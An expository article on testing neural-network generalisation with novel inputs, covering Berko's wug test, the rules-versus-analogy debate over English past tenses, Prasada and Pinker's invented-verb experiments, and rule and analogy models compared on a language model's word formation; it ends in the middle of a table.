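# How to test whether a neural network generalises to novel inputs

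## What a test on novel inputs is meant to show

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers to the examples are correct. People then use the network on inputs that were not among the examples, and it generalises if it still answers correctly. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, roughly define good generalisation as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience.

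A network learns from training items, and researchers then examine it on test items. A high score on the training items is little evidence that the network generalises, because a program could get the same score by storing each item with its answer and looking the answers up. So researchers normally set some items aside before training begins and use them for the test. A program that only looks up stored answers will fail on these held-out items, because it has no answers stored for them.

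Testing a network on held-out items rules out only that it memorised the answers to those exact items. For decades, as Hupkes and colleagues describe, the standard procedure was to split a dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so the two parts differ only by chance. Most test items closely resemble some training item, and a program can score very well by giving each test item the answer of the training item most similar to it.

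A network can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the task. In natural language inference, a standard exercise, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Hupkes and colleagues report that models could get many items right from the second sentence alone, partly because negation words tended to signal a contradiction. The held-out items were collected in the same way, so the shortcut worked on them too.

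### Berko's wug test

The surest way to get an item that a learner has never met is to invent one. Linguists call a word invented for an experiment a nonce word. The best-known experiment with nonce words is in Jean Berko's 1958 paper *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, which tested whether young children had learned the patterns by which English forms plurals, past tenses and possessives, or only a stock of separate words. Berko reasoned that a child could have memorised "witches" but not "gutches", the plural of the invented word "gutch".

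Berko prepared 27 picture cards. One showed a bird-like animal and then two of them. The experimenter told the child that this was a wug and that now there was another one, then said "There are two" and let the child finish the sentence. Other cards showed a man who knew how to rick and had done the same thing yesterday, or a niz that owned a hat. The children were four- and five-year-olds from a preschool and the 61 first-graders of a nearby school, aged five and a half to seven. Because invented words like wug have no dictionary entries, Berko used the answers of twelve adults, all college graduates, as the answer key.

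Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs" and 73% said "ricked". If they had only memorised words, they should have refused to answer, since nobody had told them the plural of "wug". Berko concluded that children of this age "operate with clearly delimited morphological rules". The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don't Know About Plurals* quotes an interview from decades later in which she still held that "young children do have rules".

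The children's answers rule out the possibility that they had only memorised words, but don't necessarily show that they had learned a rule. "Wug" sounds much like "bug", "rug" and "mug", so a child who knew those words could produce "wugs" by treating the new word like them.

Berko's other results give mixed evidence on whether people inflect new words by copying similar ones. Although 91% of the children could produce "glasses", only 36% gave "tasses" as the plural of tass, a word Berko had patterned on glass. Children who copied the nearest rhyme would have got it right, but 62% said "one tass, two tass", as if the final s had already made the word plural. Resemblance could also explain this answer, since tass does sound like a plural. The adults very much seem to have been copying. For the past tense of gling, 75% of them said "glang" or "glung", on the pattern of sing and cling, although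 they could have used the regular "glinged". Only one of the 86 children said "glang".

### Generalisation by rule and by analogy

Generalisation by rule means applying one operation to every member of a category, however unfamiliar. Marcus (2003) writes the English progressive as an equation, prog = stem + ing. The stem is a variable, and the operation is the same whether the stem is "walk" or a verb nobody has said before.

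Generalisation by analogy means treating a new item like the known items it most resembles. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, define it as a proportion. Given a known pair, *a* and *b*, and a new form *c* that resembles *a*, the learner picks the *x* that is to *c* as *b* is to *a*. For example, a learner that knows *walk* and *walked* would turn the made-up verb *dalk* into *dalked*.

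Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish rules from analogies by how a learner matches a new item against what it has stored. A rule's condition is more abstract than the item (anything that barks and is furry is a dog), and the item either meets it or does not. In an analogy, the learner compares the item with stored cases that are just as detailed, and the match is a matter of degree. If the stored cases are fully detailed and the match must also be exact, the learner has only a "memory bank", which cannot generalise.

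When a pattern is regular, a rule and an analogy lead to the same answers, so it helps to have a neutral term, rule-like behaviour, for output that fits a general rule whatever mechanism produced it. Language models (networks trained on large bodies of text) consistently make verbs agree with their subjects, even in pairs they have not seen together, and researchers had taken this as a sign that the models had inferred rules. Hofmann and colleagues object that agreement is so regular that a learner working purely by analogy would be just as consistent. Rumelhart and McClelland had already argued in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, the 1986 chapter that presented the first past-tense network, that lawful behaviour can come from a mechanism that contains no statement of the law, much as a honeycomb gets its regular structure from balls of wax pressing on one another.

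Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, give a more everyday example. One driver stops at a red light because he knows the traffic regulations. Another has never heard of them and stops because the colour is pretty. "Stop at red" describes what both drivers do, but only the first is following it as a rule. Watching them at a thousand more red lights would not tell them apart, but a pretty red lantern at the roadside might. A test on novel inputs likewise needs an input on which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

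Researchers still dispute how sharp the distinction is between using rules and using stored examples. Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, argued that children produce forms they have never heard entirely by analogy across stored examples, with no stored rule. Ambridge (2020), in *Abstractions made of exemplars*, agreed with critics that the choice between examples and abstractions was something of a false dichotomy. Hahn and Chater also point out that any computation can be written as a set of rules at some level of description, even a procedure that copies the nearest neighbour. The claim that a network "uses rules" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the level of description, such as that of whole words and endings.

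### An invented example with three learners

In this invented example, three programs learn the past tense from the same four verbs: walk–walked, play–played, jump–jumped and sing–sang.

The lookup table stores the four pairs and gives no output for any other verb. The nearest-neighbour learner also stores the pairs. Given a new verb, it finds the stored verb that can be turned into the new one with the fewest letter substitutions, insertions or deletions, and forms the past tense in the same way. The rule learner stores "sing" as an exception and adds "-ed" to every other verb.

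| Test verb | Closest training verb | Lookup table | Nearest neighbour | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk (seen) | walk, 0 changes | walked | walked | walked |
| sing (seen) | sing, 0 changes | sang | sang | sang |
| dalk (new, rhymes) | walk, 1 change | no answer | dalked | dalked |
| blay (new, rhymes) | play, 1 change | no answer | blayed | blayed |
| zhulmp (new, odd) | jump, 3 changes | no answer | zhulmped | zhulmped |
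| fsinth (new, odd) | sing, 3 changes | no answer | fsanth | fsinthed |

All three programs are perfect on the seen verbs. The rhyming verbs rule out the lookup table. The other two programs differ only on the odd-sounding verbs, so a researcher who stopped at the rhyming verbs might well report that both had learned the rule.

Even then, only one of the two odd verbs distinguishes a nearest-neighbour learner from one that has learned the rule. The closest training verb to zhulmp is jump, which is regular, so copying it gives the same result as adding -ed. If sing had not been in the training list, the nearest-neighbour learner would have added -ed to everything, and no test verb, however odd, would have exposed it. Choosing items far from the training data is therefore not enough. The test builder has to work out beforehand what each kind of learner would do with an item, and keep the items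 on which they would give different answers.

A verb like gling, which rhymes with sing, separates the two programs only because the rule learner above is so simple. Hahn and Chater note that a rule account can add special rules for families such as sing and ring, and a learner with those rules would also say "glang". Berko's adults could have been using such rules or going by the similarity to sing. It is harder to think of a sensible rule that turns fsinth into fsanth.

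### What counts as novel

A body of data has a distribution: some inputs are common in it and others rare, and certain answers go with certain inputs. In symbols, with *x* for the input and *y* for the answer,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often each input turns up and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is, given the input. A random split leaves both factors the same in training and test. For that situation, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, explain, mathematical theories can specify when a model that learned from a random sample will probably make few errors on further data. Once the test data come from a different distribution, no guarantee holds in the general case, and one has to try it and see.

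An out-of-distribution test uses items that differ systematically from the training data in a stated way. Usually the tester wants the distribution of inputs, p(x), to change while the relation between inputs and right answers, p(y | x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the right answers change as well, it is unclear what a good response would be. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. They also found numerous studies that assumed a difference between training and test data without checking it, so it is important to state what the difference is.

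Four kinds of novelty are worth keeping apart, because success with one is weak evidence about the others.

The weakest kind of novel input is a new item, which only has to be absent from the training data. Dalk is a new item, and so is every test item in a random split without duplicates.

An item unlike any training item is a harder test. Fsinth is a distant item because it isn't similar to any of the four training verbs, while dalk is a near one. These labels depend on how we measure similarity, so a measure based on sound could rank the verbs differently from the letter counting used in the example above.

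A novel input can also be a new combination of familiar parts. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses coloured shapes to show why this can reveal more than an input with an unfamiliar part. A learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple diamond called "fep", and must then name a green circle, a shape it has not seen in training. A learner who goes by colour will say "dax", but so will one who goes by overall similarity, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. If training also includes a purple circle called "fep", the colour rule still gives "dax", but similarity no longer clearly favours that name, because the green circle now shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps.

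Dasgupta and colleagues measure this by subtracting a learner's accuracy with the extra example from its accuracy without it. A pure rule learner shows no drop in accuracy, and a larger drop means that the learner relies more on similarity. On a simple task with points in a plane, a linear classifier, which can only follow a rule, showed no drop. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that works by similarity to stored data, showed a large one. Small neural networks fell in between, and larger networks relied more on similarity. In these results, rule and analogy are two ends of a scale, along which learners differ in how many features they use.

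People who deploy models tend to encounter data from new sources, such as reviews of a product that did not exist at training time, internet slang given to a translation system trained on edited text, or documents from a later year. Tests on such data are clearly relevant in practice, but their results are hard to interpret. Vocabulary, topic, style and sentence length may all change together, outside the experimenter's control, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which change caused it.

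The GenBench classification, which Hupkes and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, sorts experiments more finely. It was the first result of a larger project, also called GenBench (University of Amsterdam, 2023). The classification places each experiment on five axes: the motive for the test, the type of generalisation, the type of data shift, the source of the shift, and the stage between pretraining (a language model's first training, on a very large body of text) and testing at which the shift occurs. The preprint classified 619 experiments from 449 papers.

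## Choosing made-up words at graded distances from the training words

The distance between a made-up word and the training words depends on how the learner represents words. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 past-tense network is simple enough that a reader can trace how training on one verb changes its output for another. Its failures also led two psychologists to invent verbs at planned distances from real ones and test both people and the network on them.

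### How the 1986 network encodes a verb

The network takes the sounds of a verb's stem and produces the sounds of its past tense. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. Every input unit connects to every output unit. No unit stands for a whole word. A fixed procedure first cuts each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edge of the word as a sound. If # is the edge and A is the vowel of "came", "came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#.

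Each unit in Rumelhart and McClelland's network stands for a combination of features across a group of three sounds. One unit, for example, comes on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, so it is active for "bid" and for the middle of "came". Giving each group its own unit would have taken more than 42,000 units on each side, and words that sound alike would have overlapped too little. "Slit" and "silt", for example, have no group in common. Each group turns on 16 of the feature units. The procedure then turns on most of the units that fit the middle sound and one neighbour but not the other. Rumelhart and McClelland call this blurring, and they use it to make words overlap more, so that what the network learns from one word carries over to others.

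Each output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the input units that are on. The sum determines how likely the output unit is to come on:

net_i = Σ_j a_j · w_ij

p(a_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

Here a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, w_ij is the strength of the connection from j to output unit i, θ_i is that output unit's threshold, and T sets how random the outcome is. During training, the program compares each output unit with its correct value for the past tense. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program adds 1 to the strength of its connection from each active input unit and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit came on wrongly, the program does the reverse.

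A new verb can use the connections that earlier verbs changed only through the input units it shares with those verbs. In an invented example, an output unit that helps to spell the regular ending has a threshold of 10, T is 5, and training has left a connection of strength 1 from every input unit that the familiar regular verbs use. A new verb that activates 30 of those input units turns the output unit on with probability 0.98, while one that activates only 8 turns it on with probability 0.40. Since a past tense needs many output units to be right at once, a verb with little overlap will often produce no recognisable word. Rumelhart and McClelland accept that the network would not generalise if the stems did not resemble one another.

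### The network's failures and the comparison with children

Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on ten very common verbs, then for 190 more rounds on those ten and 410 others. They tested it on 86 rarer verbs that were not in the training set, 72 of them regular. It got more than 90% of the output features right.

The result looks worse when the output is converted into whole words. A second program turned the output features into candidate words and gave each a strength between 0 and 1. Rumelhart and McClelland counted a candidate as a response if its strength was at least 0.2. For six regular verbs (jump, pump, soak, warm, trail and glare), no candidate reached 0.2. For "mail" the network produced "membled" as well as "mailed", and for "tour" it produced "toureder" as well as "toured". Several verbs got the past-tense ending twice, as in "typeded".

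The correct form was among the responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs (83%) and was the only response for 48 (67%). In their 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince used the stricter count and reported a failure rate of one third. They judged 20 of the 24 failures to be seriously wrong, meaning quite unlike the confusions one might expect from people.

Pinker and Prince attributed these failures to the network having nothing that stands for "any stem", as the variable in a rule does. The network responds to particular sound features, so a verb with the wrong features may get no clear response. They also noticed that the verbs it failed on tended to resemble one another (jump and pump, soak and smoke, trail and mail), which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody had chosen the 72 verbs for their distance from the training verbs, so the failures might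 have had something other than distance in common.

Rumelhart and McClelland had already argued that the network's deficiencies need not be much greater than those of speakers with comparable experience, since Berko's children gave regular past tenses for her invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such tasks notoriously underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who have no trouble producing the past tense of "soak" in ordinary conversation.

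The 51% also comes from a different kind of verb. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, point out that many of Berko's verbs happened to resemble irregular ones: spow is like throw, rick like stick, and mott like got. A child who does not say "spowed" may be influenced by "threw" rather than unsure what to do with an unfamiliar sound. "Jump" and "soak" do not resemble irregular verbs. A fair comparison needed to test people and the network on the same verbs, with resemblance to regular verbs and resemblance to irregular verbs controlled separately.

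### Sixty invented verbs in six classes

There was already good evidence that people extend irregular patterns to new verbs based on their similarity to known ones. Bybee and Moder (1983), whose results Prasada and Pinker report, asked people for the past tenses of made-up verbs that varied in how closely they resembled string, sling, fling and cling. Forty-four percent turned spling into "splung", 24% turned shink into "shunk", and only 7% turned sid into "sud". Bybee and Moder suspected that regular verbs might work the same way, but had no data on them.

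It is hard to invent a verb that resembles no regular verb, because English-speaking adults know thousands of regular verbs, which cover most of the sounds that English allows. Prasada and Pinker judged similarity mainly by rhyme, since rhyme seems to matter most when people extend irregular patterns. They invented 60 one-syllable verbs in six classes of ten. Three classes of pseudo-irregular verbs lie at increasing distances from families of irregular verbs, and three classes of pseudo-regular verbs lie at increasing distances from regular verbs.

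| Class | Examples | How Prasada and Pinker built it | Irregular rhymes | Regular rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-irregular, near | spling, preed | Rhymes with the core of an irregular family | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Pseudo-irregular, intermediate | ning, frink | A near verb with its first or last consonants changed | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Pseudo-irregular, distant | nist, trisp | A near verb with both changed | 0 | 2.4 |
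| Pseudo-regular, near | plip, greem | Rhymes with many regular verbs | 0 | 7.2 |
| Pseudo-regular, intermediate | smaig, ploab | Opening and ending found in no English verb | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudo-regular, distant | ploamph, smeerg | The same, and the final consonant cluster is also found in no English verb | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the average number of real one-syllable verbs that rhyme with a member of the class. An irregular verb counted only if its past tense followed the right pattern, so "string" counted for "spling" but "bring" did not. For verbs with the vowel of "plip", only the ending could be new, because English verbs already use the available openings with that vowel.

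All the pseudo-regular verbs contain vowels that change in some irregular verbs, so people could have answered "plup" for plip. The rhyme count is zero for both the intermediate and the distant pseudo-regular verbs, so the distinction between them depends on how strange their final consonants are. Someone building a similar test today would want a measure of distance that still varies among words with a rhyme count of zero.

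### What people and the network did

Prasada and Pinker gave 24 adults the verbs with invented meanings. A participant might read that "cleef" meant to slide from side to side, then fill in its past tense in a sentence about a library ladder. They mixed invented nouns and adjectives in with the verbs. Different participants got different pairings of word and meaning, and each meaning appeared once with a verb from every class, so an advantage for one class could not come from its meanings. Participants then went through the questionnaire again and could add any other forms that seemed likely.

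People wrote regular past tenses for an average of 9.5 out of every ten pseudo-regular verbs in the near class (e.g. "plipped"), 9.2 in the intermediate class and 8.9 in the distant class (e.g. "ploamphed"). The decline was not statistically significant.

People gave more irregular forms for made-up verbs that were more similar to real irregular verbs, as Bybee and Moder had found. For ten pseudo-irregular verbs, people gave 5.9 forms other than the regular one in the near class, 4.6 in the intermediate class and 3.7 in the distant class. The regular form was still more common in all six classes, and only four of the 60 verbs got at least as many other forms as regular ones.

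Prasada and Pinker then trained a copy of the 1986 network on 422 common verbs, 341 regular and 81 irregular, for 200 rounds. They counted rhymes again, this time in the training list, because the distance that matters is from the words the learner was trained on. The near pseudo-regular verbs had nine regular rhymes in the list, and the other two classes had none. The network produced a regular past tense for seven of the ten near verbs, four of the intermediate ones and one of the distant ones. Its other answers included "fraced" for slace, "bro" for ploanth and "freezled" for frilg.

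The network is 25 percentage points behind people on near verbs and 79 points behind on distant verbs. However, each class has only ten verbs. If distance made no difference, a gap as wide as that between seven out of ten and one out of ten would have a probability of about 2% by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. The gaps between seven and four and between four and one could easily be chance (about 37% and 30%). The results are enough to show that the network does worse on distant verbs than on near ones, but not where the decline happens.

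### Ruling out other explanations

Made-up verbs far from the training words are odd even before they are put in the past tense. People may dislike "ploamphed" because they already dislike "ploamph", and the network may fail on the verb because it cannot handle the sounds. Prasada and Pinker ran controls for both possibilities.

In two further experiments, people rated how natural the verbs sounded on a seven-point scale. They rated the plain stem, as in "John likes to ploamph", and a past tense, either regular or with a changed vowel. In the first of these experiments, with 20 people, ratings of the regular past tenses fell with distance from regular verbs, but ratings of the stems fell further. After Prasada and Pinker adjusted for the stem ratings, distance from regular verbs had no effect on ratings of the regular forms, but distance from irregular verbs still affected ratings of the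 irregular forms.

The first questionnaire asked how good the past tense sounded, which could have led people to rate the word's sound instead of its grammar. In the second experiment, 22 people instead judged how likely each form was, and they rated all the past tenses before they saw any stems to rate. The result was the same.

Prasada and Pinker first checked whether the network could output forms such as "ploamphed" at all. They trained it on the regular past tenses of the 60 invented verbs, using each form as both the input and the correct output, and it reproduced 59 of them.

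They then trained a network on the original 422 verbs to copy each stem unchanged. Of the pseudo-regular verbs, which it had not seen, it correctly copied nine near, nine intermediate and ten distant ones, so strange sounds alone did not prevent it from copying new verbs.

A third possibility was that the irregular verbs interfered, because they made up a larger share of the network's training than of an adult's vocabulary. Prasada and Pinker trained another network on the 341 regular verbs alone. It gave a regular past tense for seven, six and two verbs, hardly better than before, even though every verb in its training set took the same ending.

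| Learner and task | Near | Intermediate | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, past tense | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Network, past tense | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Network trained only to copy the stem | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Network trained on regular verbs only | 7 | 6 | 2 |

All figures are out of ten pseudo-regular verbs. The last two rows give the most informative comparison in the table, because neither network had to learn any irregular past tenses. Prasada and Pinker suggest two causes for the difference. The first is that copying only requires each input unit to activate the matching output unit, regardless of the other units. To form the past tense, the network must choose between three pronunciations of the ending (as in "walked", "jogged" and "melted"). This choice depends on combinations of active units, and a strange verb may activate a combination that never occurred in training. The second cause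 is specific to the 1986 encoding, which uses many redundant units to represent the end of a word. Copying keeps the stem's last sounds at the end of the word, but adding -ed moves them inside it, where fewer units represent them.

So some of the network's failure on distant verbs comes from how it encodes words, and a network with a different encoding might not have that problem. The controls rule out strange sounds and irregular verbs as the whole explanation, but learning by similarity isn't the only explanation left.

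The network also had less experience than the adults, since it was trained on only 422 verbs and they knew thousands. Prasada and Pinker doubted that training on more verbs would bring it level with the adults, because ploamph breaks the sound rules of English and no number of real English verbs would cover words like it. They also cite recordings of a child called Abe, who produced past tenses such as "eat lunched" and "poonked" at an age when children know about as many regular verbs as the network was trained on. Abe's examples are suggestive, but nobody had tested children on the 60 made-up verbs.

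### How the choice of verbs decides the score

Suppose a researcher reports a single accuracy for this network on new regular verbs. If *s* is the share of near verbs in the test and the rest are distant, the network's expected score is

score = 70% · s + 10% · (1 − s)

and for people the two percentages are 95 and 89.

| Test verbs | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| All near | 70% | 95% |
| Nine near for every distant one | 64% | 94% |
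| Equal numbers | 40% | 92% |
| All distant | 10% | 89% |

Only the test list changes from row to row; the network's connections stay the same. A researcher who used the first list might conclude that the network has largely learned the regular past tense and needs more training, while one who used the last list would conclude that it has not learned the rule at all. The average of 40% is the least useful figure, because a network that got 40% right at every distance would have the same average but a quite different problem, so it is better to report accuracy separately at each distance.

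Published results can differ because the test words were at different distances from the training words. Plunkett and Marchman (1990) trained a network with an extra layer of units on 458 invented stems, and with large vocabularies it got 90% of 50 new stems right. Prasada and Pinker object that the training and test stems came from the same small region of possible sounds, so all 50 were comparable to plip and none to ploamph. Egedi and Sproat (1991) also added a layer, and used a more realistic encoding of sounds, but tested their network on real English verbs. It got 62% of new regular verbs right and distorted a quarter of them beyond recognition, giving "wok" for wink and "conflafted" for conflict. These two scores don't show which network generalises better.

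### Instance-based models and distant verbs

Prasada and Pinker concluded that people inflect regular verbs with a rule that ignores sound, and irregular verbs from a memory in which similar verbs reinforce each other. One objection is that they had shown only that a particular network fails. In *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, Eddington (2000) applied two instance-based models to the same data. These models, one of which was Analogical Modeling of Language, work by analogy to stored examples. Proponents hold that such models match people's inflections with a single mechanism.

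An instance-based model might succeed on ploamph where the network fails. The network's correct output units come on only if the new verb overlaps enough with the training verbs, whereas a nearest-neighbour learner uses the closest stored verb, however distant it is. That verb will probably be regular, because 81% of the 422 training verbs were regular and the pseudo-regular test verbs had no irregular rhymes. The learner would then add -ed, as a rule would. The same thing happened with zhulmp in the invented example of three learners.

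The pseudo-irregular verbs do not distinguish a rule from analogy either. A learner that copies similar verbs should often say "splung", but so should people with the rule and memory that Prasada and Pinker propose, because in their theory a strong resemblance to irregular verbs can block the rule. On average, these verbs also rhyme with more regular verbs than irregular ones, so copying could produce either a regular or an irregular past tense. The experiment is good evidence against a learner that needs a lot of overlap with known verbs, but much weaker evidence for a rule over every kind of analogy.

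### Networks that learn a default

A default is the form that a speaker uses when nothing more specific applies. Prasada and Pinker argued that a single network would struggle to learn one because the task has conflicting requirements. The network has to treat all stems alike to add -ed to any of them, but it has to distinguish similar stems to learn that "ring" becomes "rang" and "bring" becomes "brought". It also has to copy the rest of the stem accurately, sound by sound.

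One way round this is to build copying into the network. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991) connected each input unit directly to its twin in the output, so their network did not have to learn to copy. Prasada and Pinker thought that this network would probably extend the regular ending well, though nobody had tested it on new verbs. They objected that a built-in copying path is already part of a rule. The objection seems right, and it applies to any test of this kind, because success on distant items is evidence about what a network learned only to the extent that its designer did not build in the ability to handle them.

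A second argument concerned frequency. The regular ending is by far the most common in English, so a network might add it to new verbs for that reason alone. Daugherty and Hare (1994), in *The English past tense*, addressed the claim that the 1986 network can learn a default only if it covers a much larger class of words than any other pattern. The obvious test is a language in which the default is rare, and Arabic seemed to be one. Its most common plurals change the inside of the noun and apply to families of nouns with similar shapes, while a regular suffix is used for names, many borrowed words and the letters of the alphabet. Prasada and Pinker predicted that a network relying on frequency would fail on Arabic plurals.

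Forrester and Plunkett (1994), in *Learning the Arabic Plural*, argued that networks can learn a default pattern that only a minority of words follow. In principle, a network can do this if the words that follow other patterns form compact clusters of similar words and the default words are scattered everywhere else. A new word outside the clusters will then resemble the default words more, even though there are few of them. The result therefore depends on where the training words lie as well as how many there are.

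German was the other main case, because the -s plural is rare but several researchers considered it the default. Nakisa and Hahn (1996), in *Where Defaults Don't Help*, tested three simple learners on the plurals of new German nouns, using a set of 8,598 non-compound nouns. A nearest-neighbour program got 71.0% right, a model that weighs similarity to many stored nouns got 75.0%, and a network got 83.5%. All three did better than a hybrid in which a network handles familiar patterns and a default rule handles the rest. Nakisa and Hahn, in *The Dual-Route Model of the English Past Tense*, called English "another case where defaults don't help". But the German test used real nouns, many of which presumably resembled training nouns. It shows that a default rule adds nothing on typical new words, but not how the learners would treat a made-up German noun as unusual as *ploamph*.

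Researchers have since trained past-tense networks of quite different designs, so these figures are not a guide to what networks can do now.

### The case against a separate rule

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed 25 years of this debate and found it unclear who had "won". The most direct attack on the rule is McClelland and Patterson's 2002 review, *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. They took three predictions from the theory that regular verbs have their own mechanism: children should acquire the rule suddenly, it should apply uniformly to all verbs, and illness or injury should be able to damage only the rule.

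On the first, they cite a new analysis of recordings of three children, whose use of the regular past tense rose gradually over about a year. On the third, they discuss a brain-damaged patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones. This looks like damage to a rule, but the regular forms in that study also ended in longer groups of consonants (2.0 consonants on average, against 1.2), so they may have been harder to say. As with the distant verbs, the words differed in sound as well as in the property the researchers wanted to study.

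The prediction about uniformity applies most directly to invented verbs. In one experiment that McClelland and Patterson cite, Ramscar (2002) varied the meaning of the made-up verb "frink" by putting it into different contexts. When the context suggested a meaning like "drink", people tended to give the past tense as "frank", and when it suggested "blink", "frinked" became more common. A measure based on sound alone would put "frink" at the same distance from the training words in both cases. A test that gives its invented words meanings therefore needs to control those meanings, as Prasada and Pinker did by rotating theirs across the classes.

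McClelland and Patterson also dispute the adjustment for stem ratings. People rated "ploamphed" lower than "plipped", and Prasada and Pinker removed the difference by adjusting for how people rated the stem "ploamph". But in these verbs, sounding odd is almost perfectly correlated with lacking similar regular verbs. If similarity to regular verbs makes a regular past tense sound better, adjusting for oddness would remove that effect along with the effect of oddness.

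The objection weakens the claim that similarity doesn't influence how people inflect regular verbs. It affects the production results much less, since they needed no adjustment. People supplied the regular form for 89% of distant verbs, and the network did so for 10%. Prasada and Pinker acknowledged that their materials left the smaller effect uncertain, and suggested repeating the experiment in a language where a stem can sound normal and still be unlike the regular words. Albright and Hayes found a way to test the effect in English, using normal-sounding invented verbs, and people rated regular past tenses higher when similar real verbs were consistently regular.

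## Comparing the network with an explicit rule model and an explicit analogy model

In *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, Albright and Hayes (2003) used a program with many rules and no analogy to explain why people's ratings of regular past tenses depend on similar verbs. That dependence is therefore not clear evidence for analogy, and a fair test of rules against analogy needs an explicit model of each. Hofmann and colleagues took one existing program of each kind, gave both the relevant words from a language model's training text, and checked which better predicted the language model's answers on made-up words.

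The comparison only works on a pattern that varies. The language model was GPT-J, a 2021 model with about six billion weights, and its training text, the Pile, is public. The Pile contains 1,502 different nouns formed from adjectives in -ish, such as "selfishness", and all of them end in -ness, so a rule and an analogy give the same answer, as they do for subject-verb agreement. Adjectives in -ive are more useful because some form nouns with -ity ("sensitivity") and others with -ness ("manipulativeness"), so a rule and an analogy can give different answers for a new adjective.

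### The analogy model

The Generalized Context Model began as a psychological model of how people sort things into categories. It stores every training word together with its class, which for an adjective is the ending of its noun. Given a new word, it measures the distance to each stored word, converts the distance into a similarity, and adds up the similarities for each class:

S(class) = Σ_j n_j · exp(−d_j / s)

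share(-ity) = S(-ity) / (S(-ity) + S(-ness))

The sum runs over the stored words of the class. The distance from the new word to stored word j is d_j, and the scale s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With type frequency, each word counts once, so n_j is always 1. With token frequency, n_j is the number of times word j occurs in the training text. When the model has to choose one ending, it takes the one whose class has the larger sum.

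To get the distances, the program lines up the sounds of two words and compares them pair by pair. *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy* (Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the made-up verb "splive". It shares its first sound and last two sounds with "strive", and the sounds in between are similar. "Strive" therefore adds a lot to the sum for "splove", while regular verbs such as "hive" add to the sum for "splived".

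If the scale is very small, only the closest stored word has any influence, so the model behaves like the nearest-neighbour learner in the earlier invented example. If the scale is very large, distance hardly matters, so the model just counts the words in each class.

### The rule model

The Minimal Generalization Learner, described in Albright and Hayes's *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, starts with one rule for each training word, such as "add a t sound to *miss*" and "add a t sound to *press*". When two rules make the same change, the program merges them into a new rule that keeps whatever the two words share next to the change and lets the rest vary. *Miss* and *press* both end in s after a similar vowel, so the merged rule adds t to any verb that ends this way.

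The program merges that rule with the one for "laugh" by keeping only what s and f have in common. Both are voiceless fricatives (hissing sounds made without the voice), so the new rule adds t to any verb ending in one. Merging this rule with the one for "jump" gives a rule for voiceless consonants more generally. The program keeps the narrower rules too, so several rules may apply to the same new verb.

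Each rule then gets a score. Its scope is the number of training words it applies to, its hits are the words for which it gives the right result, and its reliability is hits divided by scope. A rule that is right for 5 words out of 5 has a higher reliability than one that is right for 990 out of 1,000, although there is much more evidence for the second. Albright and Hayes correct for this by using a cautious estimate, which they call confidence:

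p* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z · √(p*(1 − p*) / scope)

The number z sets how severe the correction is. With z = 1, the 5-out-of-5 rule has a confidence of 0.79 and the 990-out-of-1,000 rule has 0.99.

For a new word, the program applies the most confident rule for each possible change and gives the resulting past tense that rule's confidence. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) illustrate this in *Are we there yet?* with the made-up verb "gleed". One rule adds -ed after t or d, as in "needed", and gives "gleeded". Another changes the vowel between r or l and d, as in "read" and "lead", and gives "gled".

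Some of the merged rules are so broad that they cover words unlike anything in training. Albright and Hayes report that their program gives the correct regular past tense for *ploamph*, so a rule model of this kind can handle the verbs that the 1986 network got wrong. But it produces a very large number of rules. In *Were We There Already?*, Wilson and Li (2021) got tens of thousands for each of German, English and Dutch from a stripped-down version of the program. They also proved Albright and Hayes's conjecture that the program can find every possible rule without merging two rules that are both already general.

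### Both models on one invented adjective

Suppose a new adjective has three stored neighbours with the same suffix. Two take -ity and are each at distance 1, and the third takes -ness and is at distance 0.5. The scale is 1. In the rule model, a single rule, "add -ity after this suffix", covers all three neighbours. This example omits the rule model's correction for small numbers.

| Case | Analogy: sum for -ity | Analogy: sum for -ness | Analogy: share for -ity | Reliability of the -ity rule |
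|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word counts once | 0.736 | 0.607 | 55% | 67% |
| The -ness word is ten times as frequent, and frequency counts | 0.736 | 6.065 | 11% | 17% |
| Each word counts once, but the -ness word is at distance 2 | 0.736 | 0.135 | 84% | 67% |

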